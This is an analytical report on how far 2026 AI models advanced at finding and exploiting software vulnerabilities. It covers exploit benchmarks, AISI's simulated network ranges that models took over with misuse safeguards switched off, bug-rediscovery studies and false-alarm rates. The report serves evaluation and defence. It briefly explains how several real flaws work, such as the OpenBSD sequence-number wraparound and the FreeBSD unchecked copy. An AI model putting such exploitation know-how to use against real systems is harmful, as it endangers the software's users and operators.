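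Bajaj and colleagues found an example in the core of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment in the code, the program should reuse a piece of memory if it was large enough, but the code had the comparison backwards and reused the memory when it was too small. The flaw was in macOS from September 2023 until March 2026. A fuzzer could have found it only with a harness that varied both the size of the memory and the amount of incoming data, but anyone who compared the comment with the line below it could see the mistake.

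The same ability helps find flaws that never cause a crash. A missing permission check, for example, leaves no faulty line for an older tool to match. Bajaj and colleagues found agents well suited to finding such flaws, because an agent can work out what an application should allow and write a test for it. Their results on web applications also showed that agents make more mistakes with these flaws.

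The flaws in FFmpeg, SQLite and Apple's code fit Stenberg's observation that AI tools find new instances of familiar errors. Programmers have long known about backwards comparisons and about markers that a program wrongly treats as ordinary values.

### Is the method new?

A language model's way of looking for bugs is new compared with fuzzing and static analysis. It can infer what the code should do, identify a specific possible mistake, and design a test for it. Symbolic execution also works out a test from the code, but only to reach a particular place or condition. Human researchers already use a method similar to the language model's. The Big Sleep team wrote that its agent's working notes read "a little bit like a human researcher", with some ideas abandoned along the way.

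It is harder to say how many more flaws the new method finds overall. Anthropic's reports on OpenBSD and FFmpeg do not show what the model missed. Sheng and colleagues did count misses, but every flaw in their tests triggers a sanitizer. The tests therefore exclude permission errors and other flaws that don't cause a crash, where reading the code should help most.

The method predates Mythos Preview. Big Sleep was reading code, forming hypotheses and testing them in 2024. An AI system from the start-up AISLE found all 12 new vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026, according to the company's account in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). Carlini and colleagues used the same scaffold for Mythos Preview as in their earlier searches, so any sudden advance in April 2026 came from the model's skill rather than a new search method.

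## Did the 2026 models break from the earlier trend?

Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend set by earlier models on most measures of hacking skill, and later models have gone further. The size of its lead is uncertain because it solved nearly everything in several of the tests researchers had been using to track progress. Most of the evidence is about building exploits rather than finding flaws.

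### Anthropic's two comparisons

Early in 2026, Opus 4.6 found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for them, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but got no further.

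These exploits would not have taken over an ordinary copy of Firefox. Anthropic wrote in its account of the original experiment that it had removed some of the browser's defences from the test version. The most important was the sandbox, which limits the damage when an attacker takes control of the code behind a web page.

The other comparison used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash the model could cause from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

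| | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tier 3 | 1 | a handful at tiers 3 and 4 |
| Tier 4 | 0 | (counted with tier 3) |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes as the earlier models. The striking difference was at tier 5, where it took full control of ten fully patched programs, although it succeeded at this in only ten of 7,000 runs.

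Both comparisons set Mythos Preview only against its recent predecessors, so neither can show a break from the earlier trend. A count of finished exploits can also rise sharply when the underlying skill improves steadily. If an exploit takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right, a model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time will finish about 0.6% of the exploits it attempts. At 90% per step, it will finish about 35%. Raising the success rate per step by half therefore increases the number of working exploits almost sixtyfold.

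### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Cheng and colleagues describe two harder tests that academic researchers published in May 2026. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security firm Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable program and the patch, and must build an exploit. A program then checks which of 16 abilities the exploit gives an attacker, from minor ones up to running any code the attacker likes. This partial credit makes it easier to tell steady improvement from a jump. Unlike the Firefox experiment, the test leaves V8's own sandbox on.

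Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did twice using its developer's own scaffold. The partial scores, however, rose gradually. Every model could trigger the flaws, but only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress towards an exploit inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. In one case, it carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

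Researchers at four universities and institutes, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, built a broader test, ExploitGym, from 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. The model has two hours to exploit each vulnerability, with several standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if they include successes that used a different flaw from the intended one.

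Many of the 898 flaws probably can't lead to a full exploit. The test's creators told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% could, which would mean Mythos Preview succeeded on around 27% of those.

Outsiders designed these tests, but Anthropic ran its own models on them. It sent its ExploitBench results and transcripts to the test's creators, who verified them.

### Measuring skill in hours of human work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks progress across many models using time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI explains the method in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

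AISI tests models on self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness. It records how long each task takes a human, having timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

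To keep models comparable, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task, which is a small budget for this kind of work. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, so the results understate what the models could do with more resources.

It then fits a curve through the best models at each date, assuming that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *m* months is:

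starting horizon × 2^(*m*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, so progress seemed to be speeding up before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the gap. Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025, a little over six months before announcing Mythos Preview. At one doubling every 4.7 months, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have grown to about 40 by April 2026. At one doubling every 8 months, it would have reached about 28. But Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks rated at eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and the sixth too after AISI lifted the token limit.

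On the 4.7-month trend, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would have taken until about the end of August 2027. Taken literally, this would put Mythos Preview nearly 17 months ahead of the trend.

But Sonnet 4.5 is a poor starting point. AISI's later report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as below the frontier in cyber skill when it came out. If the best model of September 2025 had a horizon of 32 minutes, the lead would shrink by one doubling, or 4.7 months. For the lead to disappear, that model would have needed a horizon of more than three hours, twelve times that of Sonnet 4.5. So the poor starting point probably explains only part of the gap.

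The long tasks are a more serious weakness. There are only six, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few timings of human experts for them. If the experts' estimates of how long the tasks take are too high, the models' horizons are too. A different six might have included some harder for the models. Because Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in the test, the results don't show where it would begin to fail. AISI gives no precise horizon for either model, and says it could not calculate one at all if the token limit were removed.

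The earlier trend is more solid. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

General programming shows no sign of a break as large as the one in AISI's hacking tasks. AISI used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. This is weak evidence, because a single model cannot move such an estimate very far.

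### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen sets of tasks, which mostly measure how well models build exploits, into one index. The index puts models on a common scale even if they weren't all tested on the same tasks. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and calculated when that line would have reached each new model's score.

The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing members was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were ahead of the trend even at the low ends of these intervals. But the intervals overlap, so it is less certain that Mythos Preview was further ahead than GPT-5.5.

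Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench, Anthropic's set of tests on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money). Anthropic therefore produced a good part of the data, though AISI's results support the same conclusion. Epoch AI also had to make some judgements about the scores, such as treating 65% as the highest possible result on ExploitGym, but it found that any figure of 50% or more gave much the same answer.

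A seven-month lead is much smaller than the 17-month lead in the Sonnet 4.5 example, but it is still large. On AISI's pre-April trend, a model seven months ahead would complete tasks nearly three times as long as expected for its date.

Results on SCONE-bench suggest that progress sped up before Mythos Preview, which continued the faster trend. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 smart contracts that thieves had attacked since January 2026, and measured how much money each model could steal in a simulation. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. Among Anthropic's models, the total had been doubling every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, compared with every 1.1 months before that. The measure is crude, because a single contract holding a lot of money can change a model's total considerably.

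### Why early comparisons disagreed

In the spring, some people argued, with evidence, that Mythos Preview was nothing special because GPT-5.5 was just as good. In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, according to gentic.news. On AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

Epoch AI found two explanations. One is that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI first tested an early version, taken before training was complete, which was about as skilled as GPT-5.5. The sceptics were right about that version. Anthropic released a much stronger version to Project Glasswing members on 7 April, but AISI published results for it only in May.

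The other explanation is saturation, which happens when models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer separate them. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several older tests. Some of these tests contained faulty questions, so even a perfect model could not have scored 100%. The gap between the two models became clear only when harder tests came out in May.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in August and reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI therefore used a rebuilt version of the test with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, on which the model scored 39.0%. The score may have dropped because newer flaws are harder to exploit, or because the model had read about the older ones during training, which would have inflated its original score. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, compared with 17.5%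 (157 successes) for Mythos Preview in May, though the two companies may not have used the same settings.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Real attacks take many steps across several machines, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

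In April the AI Security Institute reported that the early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, which it did in three in ten attempts. The improvement looks smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The early Mythos version failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site, although it got stuck in the office computers rather than the industrial equipment. The stronger version finished both ranges. By July, The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of The Last Ones on average.

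| Reported | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview (early version) | 3 of 10 | none | – |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview (April version) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

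*Complete attacks on AISI's ranges. A dash means that the report for that month gives no such result.*

The two older ranges lacked active defenders and defensive software, and AISI had deliberately built a route through each of them.

AISI designed Zero Energy to be harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders did not know about. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber agency, reviewed the design. The work took five months, and AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did.

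GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used that figure, although it was far from typical.

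The models also used a new approach to get in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, tested hypotheses about it and built their own tools. AISI had previously seen models apply known techniques, but had not seen this approach on its ranges.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real company's network in important ways:

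- It had automatic security controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. The test therefore does not show whether the models could have stayed hidden.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but were roughly in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold inside the company.
- It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.
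- AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so members of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released version.

The safeguards affect who can use these abilities, but not whether the models have them. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal, or that can exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower.

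### A single jump or a faster trend?

In May, AISI wrote that it could not tell whether the April models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Later results make an isolated break unlikely. Epoch AI's central estimate of Mythos Preview's lead is seven months, so if progress had otherwise continued along the earlier trend, other models would have caught up with it around November 2026. One of them was already far ahead of it by September.

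The most useful evidence comes from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks that the security company Irregular built. Several AI developers have used it, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that their scores can be compared with one another. The GPT figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Date | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 0% |
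| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

Scores changed little between April and July. GPT-5.6 Sol still hadn't matched Mythos Preview in July, so for a few months the results were consistent with a single jump. GPT-6 Astra then completed about twice as many attacks as Mythos Preview had.

GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, in which Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges rated easy, compared with Sol's 14%, and 39% on those rated hard, compared with Sol's 17%. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the ratings may be a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for models. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so at least one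 set of tests could still measure further improvement in September.

In December the UK's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Thesis9, AISI has raised its forecasts several times this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

An increase in the rate of progress since April is harder to show. The April models might have made a one-time jump, after which progress continued at its previous pace. At that pace, time horizons double every 4.7 months, so they would almost triple between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If models could just manage a 20-hour attack in April, they could manage one of nearly 60 hours by then without any acceleration.

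Zero Energy might be about that much harder than The Last Ones, or far harder. AISI says it cannot quantify the difference. It also tested only three models on Zero Energy. One always failed and the other two always succeeded, which shows a wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but not how wide. Three models from one company also cannot establish a trend. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, and to run its next version both with and without a foothold inside the network.

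## Could older or cheaper models have found the same bugs?

Older and cheaper models could have found some of the same bugs. Researchers have shown this for one of the bugs Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Other models have mostly missed the subtler bugs unless somebody first pointed them to the right code. None of the best-known comparisons gave Mythos Preview and an older model the same code, tools and budget, so the size of the advance in finding bugs is still uncertain.

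### AISLE's test on single functions

Stanislav Fort, founder of the start-up AISLE, published a test of eight small or cheap models in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on the day of Anthropic's announcement. AISLE uses whichever AI model suits the task, so it has an interest in showing that the choice of model matters little. Fort took two of Anthropic's examples, extracted the function (a named section of the program) that contained each flaw, and asked the models whether it was secure. Each model had one attempt, could not run any code, and received some explanation of what the code was for.

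The flaw in the FreeBSD operating system resembles the one in the picture app. The code sets aside 128 bytes of memory and copies in a login credential without checking its length, which the sender controls. All eight models spotted the flaw, including one small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card.

The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw is subtler. Computers number the bytes they send each other so that the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD did not check that a reported range started late enough. This is harmless by itself, but the numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, and comparing two numbers about half that distance apart gives a misleading answer. A carefully chosen range could therefore pass two checks that should be mutually exclusive and crash the system. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained all of this, though Kimi K2 explained most of it. Qwen3 32B, which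 had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". The prompt also gave the models a large hint by telling them to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

Fort tried more than 25 models on a third piece of code, which appears to pass a visitor's text to a database but actually discards it. Many of the largest models wrongly called it vulnerable, while one of the smallest got it right. He concluded that no model is best at everything and that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's lasting advantage comes from the scaffold and the security expertise built into it. He said he had not tested whether small models could find these flaws in a whole operating system.

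### What false alarms do to a search

A model could detect every flaw by calling all code flawed. Two days after Fort's post, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after it was fixed. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the fixed code in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

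A false alarm rate of 67% would make a large search almost useless, because nearly all code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed and a model flags all 10. If it also flags 67% of the 9,990 sound functions, it will produce about 6,700 false reports, and a reviewer will have to read about 670 reports for each real flaw. At a false alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 100 false reports, and the reviewer would read about 11 reports for each real flaw. At 0.1%, there would be about 10 false reports, so about half of all reports would still be wrong.

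However, the 67% comes from unusually hard cases. The repaired function is almost identical to the flawed one and still copies data from the network, while most functions in a program contain nothing that looks as suspicious.

De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, measured how much this matters for one small model, Intern-Decision-4B. The model scored a flawed function higher than an unrelated sound one about 73% of the time. When the sound function was the repaired version of the same code, the figure fell to 56%, barely better than chance. With the cut-off in the middle of its scale, the model flagged only 6% of unrelated sound functions, but caught only 15% of the flawed ones. In the program with 10,000 functions, that would mean about 600 false reports and one or two real flaws.

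### Searching a whole file

Anthropic gave each copy of Mythos Preview a file to start from, rather than a single function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to that procedure. Semgrep, which makes a static analyser, gave five models the complete files containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws and asked them to find a vulnerability. Three were leading models at the time (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and the others were DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Each model had eight attempts at each file.

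Semgrep concluded that no model found either flaw correctly, but some attempts were partly right. In two of its eight attempts at the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function and explained part of how the flaw worked. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven attempts, but only after reporting something else. Full marks also required a detail about the size of the overflow, which a programmer might not need in order to fix the flaw. On the OpenBSD file, only Qwen came close, in one attempt.

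The models did far better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function. The three leading models identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 attempts. Opus 4.6 explained the OpenBSD flaw completely in one of eight attempts and gave two of the three parts in the other seven. DeepSeek R1 once described that flaw correctly but then declared the code safe. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding which part of a file to examine, and Fort had already done that for the models.

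In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a similar test on six flaws. Some were Anthropic's examples, and the rest were FFmpeg flaws that the two researchers used public evidence to link to Mythos Preview. They gave three models the right file, tools for reading it, and three attempts at each flaw.

GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD flaw, or the FFmpeg flaw that needs 65,536 slices in one frame. Early in an attempt, the models usually settled on something else in the file that looked suspicious. Of the 53 possible flaws they submitted, 6 matched the intended flaw, and some of the others may also have been real flaws.

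The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025. The result is therefore evidence about a model nearly a year older than Mythos Preview, not about the best alternative available in April 2026.

Both tests used few attempts. A model that finds a flaw in one attempt out of ten will miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time, and three times in a row 73% of the time. David and Gervais also gave their models read-only access to the code, so the models could not run the program to test an idea. When Sheng and colleagues removed a similar kind of testing from their system, the number of flaws it found fell by almost half. Neither study included Mythos Preview, which might also fail most of the time when it gets a single attempt at the right file.

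### AISLE's scanner

Fort had meanwhile tried to answer the objection that he told the models where to look. In mid-April he released a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that reads every file in a program without running it. A cheap model first writes notes on each file, such as which data comes from outside, and uses them to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for a check that would make the flaw harmless.

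Fort tested six models on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in 1 of 18. For the three models that had also been in his earlier test, false alarms fell from 4 in 9 runs to 1 in 9, but detections fell from 9 in 9 to 6 in 9. The extra review probably explains much of the drop in false alarms, although the models were now also reading a whole file.

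| Test | What the models saw | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | the function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 fully, 1 partly |
| Semgrep | the function | all 24 attempts by the three leading models | usually most of the explanation; Gemini always missed it |
| Semgrep | the whole file | partly, in 2 of 8 attempts by the best model | mostly, in 1 of 8 attempts by the best model |
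| David and Gervais | the whole file | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| Fort, scanner | the whole file, with the model's own notes | 13 of 18 runs | not in the test |

Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model reviewed its own findings. He examined only the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence ratings, and several proved to be real. A FreeBSD developer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error about 26 years old. The model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests came to less than $100.

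This is good evidence that cheap models can find unknown flaws in an important program, but weaker evidence that they can match Mythos Preview. Fort does not say how many of the remaining hundreds were false, and he expects the scanner would miss most of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE found with its full system.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that fit on a home computer. Both missed the known flaw at first, and one hallucinated a safety check that was not in the code. But that model found the flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the file, so its first failure was bad luck. False alarms were a more lasting problem. One scan marked 30 findings as valid, but the researcher read them all and found only one real defect.

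The researcher then added a step in which the same model traced each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This cut the 30 findings to five. When the researcher separately supplied the known FreeBSD flaw as a finding, the step kept it in all five trials. A better scaffold therefore saved a human reviewer most of the work without a change of model.

### Is it the system or the model?

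In a later 2026 study, De Wachter and colleagues at the security companies Cyrex and Deus Rex searched more than 4,000 open-source projects and confirmed 187 memory errors. Conventional programs selected which functions to examine, for instance by looking for mistakes that a programmer had fixed in one function but not in a similar one nearby. The small model only set the order in which to read them.

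The researchers tested the search on 75 known vulnerabilities. The model put the flawed function among the first 25 to read in 16 cases, a modest improvement on the roughly 11 expected from random order. Most of the missed flaws never reached the model because the conventional programs had not selected them. People and stronger AI models then checked the candidates, at a cost the researchers did not record. The campaign found nothing in mature, heavily fuzzed software, where Anthropic found its best-known examples.

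Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, give a more extreme example. A system built around a tiny model found all nine flaws the researchers had planted in a program of about 550 lines. Without the system's hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of the flaws and pointed to only two of the faulty lines. The system's success came almost entirely from its older tools. The researchers had also repeatedly adjusted the system to suit these nine flaws. They tested only one size of model and do not claim that systems matter more than models.

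Other projects have used larger open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a scaffold in which one AI agent logs the search and decides which specialised agent should work next. Its designer reports finding new zero-days with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Riegler and colleagues also describe AgentFlow, a program that automatically searches for better scaffolds. With an open-weight model, it found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. The search ran on 192 processors for a week, so it was not cheap even though the model was free.

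These projects support part of AISLE's slogan. A good scaffold can get useful work out of a weak model, and some of the skill that people credit to a model comes from the system around it. But the evidence does not support the stronger claim that the model hardly matters. In David and Gervais's test, three models used the same scaffold, and one found the target five times, another once and the third never. In Fort's scanner, the weakest model found the FreeBSD flaw in one run of three and the strongest in all three. Anthropic also changed only the model in its comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects, and Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6.

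### The curl scan

Curl's security team, which knows the code well and does not sell scanners, checked the findings from a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Stenberg, who received the scan report in early May 2026, describes the result on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives about limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team considered the other an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives.

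Other AI tools, mainly from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, had examined curl over the previous eight to ten months. They had prompted the 200 to 300 fixes, and probably a dozen or more of the flaws they found received CVE numbers. Even allowing for the fact that these tools had searched first, Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than they did.

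Curl still had many flaws after Mythos Preview scanned it. AISLE (2026) writes that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research on the program. SecurityWeek reported that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, the most in any curl update. One flaw, dating from March 2001, made curl keep using an existing connection under certain conditions after the user had changed the certificate that proves their identity. It was in the code that Mythos Preview scanned, but the scan missed it.

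AISLE said it found six of the 18, including that one. According to the company's figures, quoted in Security Affairs' *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, the next most successful AI-based organisation found three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each. Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 more, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward.

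So the short list from Mythos Preview did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws. But a single scan is a poor measure of what the model can find. According to the report's notes on method, the model read the files and checked each suspected flaw by rereading the source. Anthropic's procedure also has the model execute the program, and the company made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Stenberg does not know what the curl scan cost. AISLE's figures likewise show how many flaws each group found but not how hard each group searched.

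### What Glasswing members reported

Several companies with early access reported much more than curl did. Epoch AI collected their accounts:

- Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new types of flaw.
- Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a company's own systems) in under three weeks.
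- Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, said the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, which helped it decide what to fix first. It also reported few false positives.
- Amazon Web Services said the model was better than earlier ones and suggested further improvements to some of its best-tested code.

These companies know their own software, but most of them are not neutral. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare sell security services, and Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Palo Alto Networks also did not separate Mythos Preview's results from those of OpenAI's models.

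The most striking results come from Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 and credited 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had already found 112 flaws in parts of Firefox, so the later total can't be simply the result of using AI on the browser for the first time. Firefox is much larger than curl and handles untrusted data in many more ways, which could explain part of the difference between their results. But we can't tell from these figures how many flaws Opus 4.6 would have found if Mozilla had let it search as widely as Mythos Preview.

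### More flaws, or more searching?

Epoch AI found the same problem in the overall numbers. It counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 large software organisations disclosed each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the totals to rise further, because vulnerabilities often become public some time after discovery.

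The timing points to Mythos Preview, but spending on searches rose at the same time. Project Glasswing members could search using credits from Anthropic, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. If an older model finds one serious flaw for every $10,000 of searching, a company that raises its budget from $100,000 to $360,000 will find 36 flaws instead of 10, with no improvement in the model. In practice, it would need to spend more than $360,000 to find 36, because each flaw is usually harder to find than the last.

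Separating the two causes would require knowing what each organisation spent on searching before and after April, which the CVE list doesn't include. Epoch AI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That could still matter a great deal, because people have to check the reports.

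### What critics asked Anthropic to publish

Bruce Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. Schneier and Lie found this impressive but incomplete, because it does not show how often the model flagged sound code before anyone filtered its output. They called for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic researchers.

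They also doubted that results on famous open-source programs would carry over to medical devices, industrial equipment or regional banks' software. Models have seen far less code of that kind in training.

Semgrep wants to know the false positive rate, time, cost and consistency of a search. David and Gervais ask for similar figures and add that a developer should publish its rule for when to stop searching. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a quoted cost covers the whole search or only the run that succeeded.

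There are some partial answers. Opus 4.6's perfect record in Firefox suggests that false positives are rare when a sanitizer can confirm the error. The curl report's list of vulnerabilities, which rested on reading the code alone, was less reliable. In November 2026 OpenAI published the full cost of a search of the Linux kernel. De Wachter and colleagues report that the search cost $1,213,430 and produced 948 confirmed vulnerabilities that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine, or about $1,280 each. Critics wanted this kind of figure, but one model's total does not show what an older model or a fuzzer would have found for the same money.

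### A comparison that would settle it

A fair test would give several models the same programs, the same scaffold and the same amount of money. The budget should be in money because cheap models can make more attempts. If a model finds a certain flaw with probability *p* in each attempt, and the budget pays for *n* attempts, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose an expensive model has a 30% chance of finding a particular bug on each $50 attempt, while a cheap one has a 2% chance on each $1 attempt. For $50, the cheap model can make 50 attempts, which give it a 64% chance of finding the bug if the attempts are independent. But if the bug is beyond the cheap model's ability, its chance is zero however many attempts it makes. Extra attempts also produce extra false reports, so the budget has to include paying people to check them.

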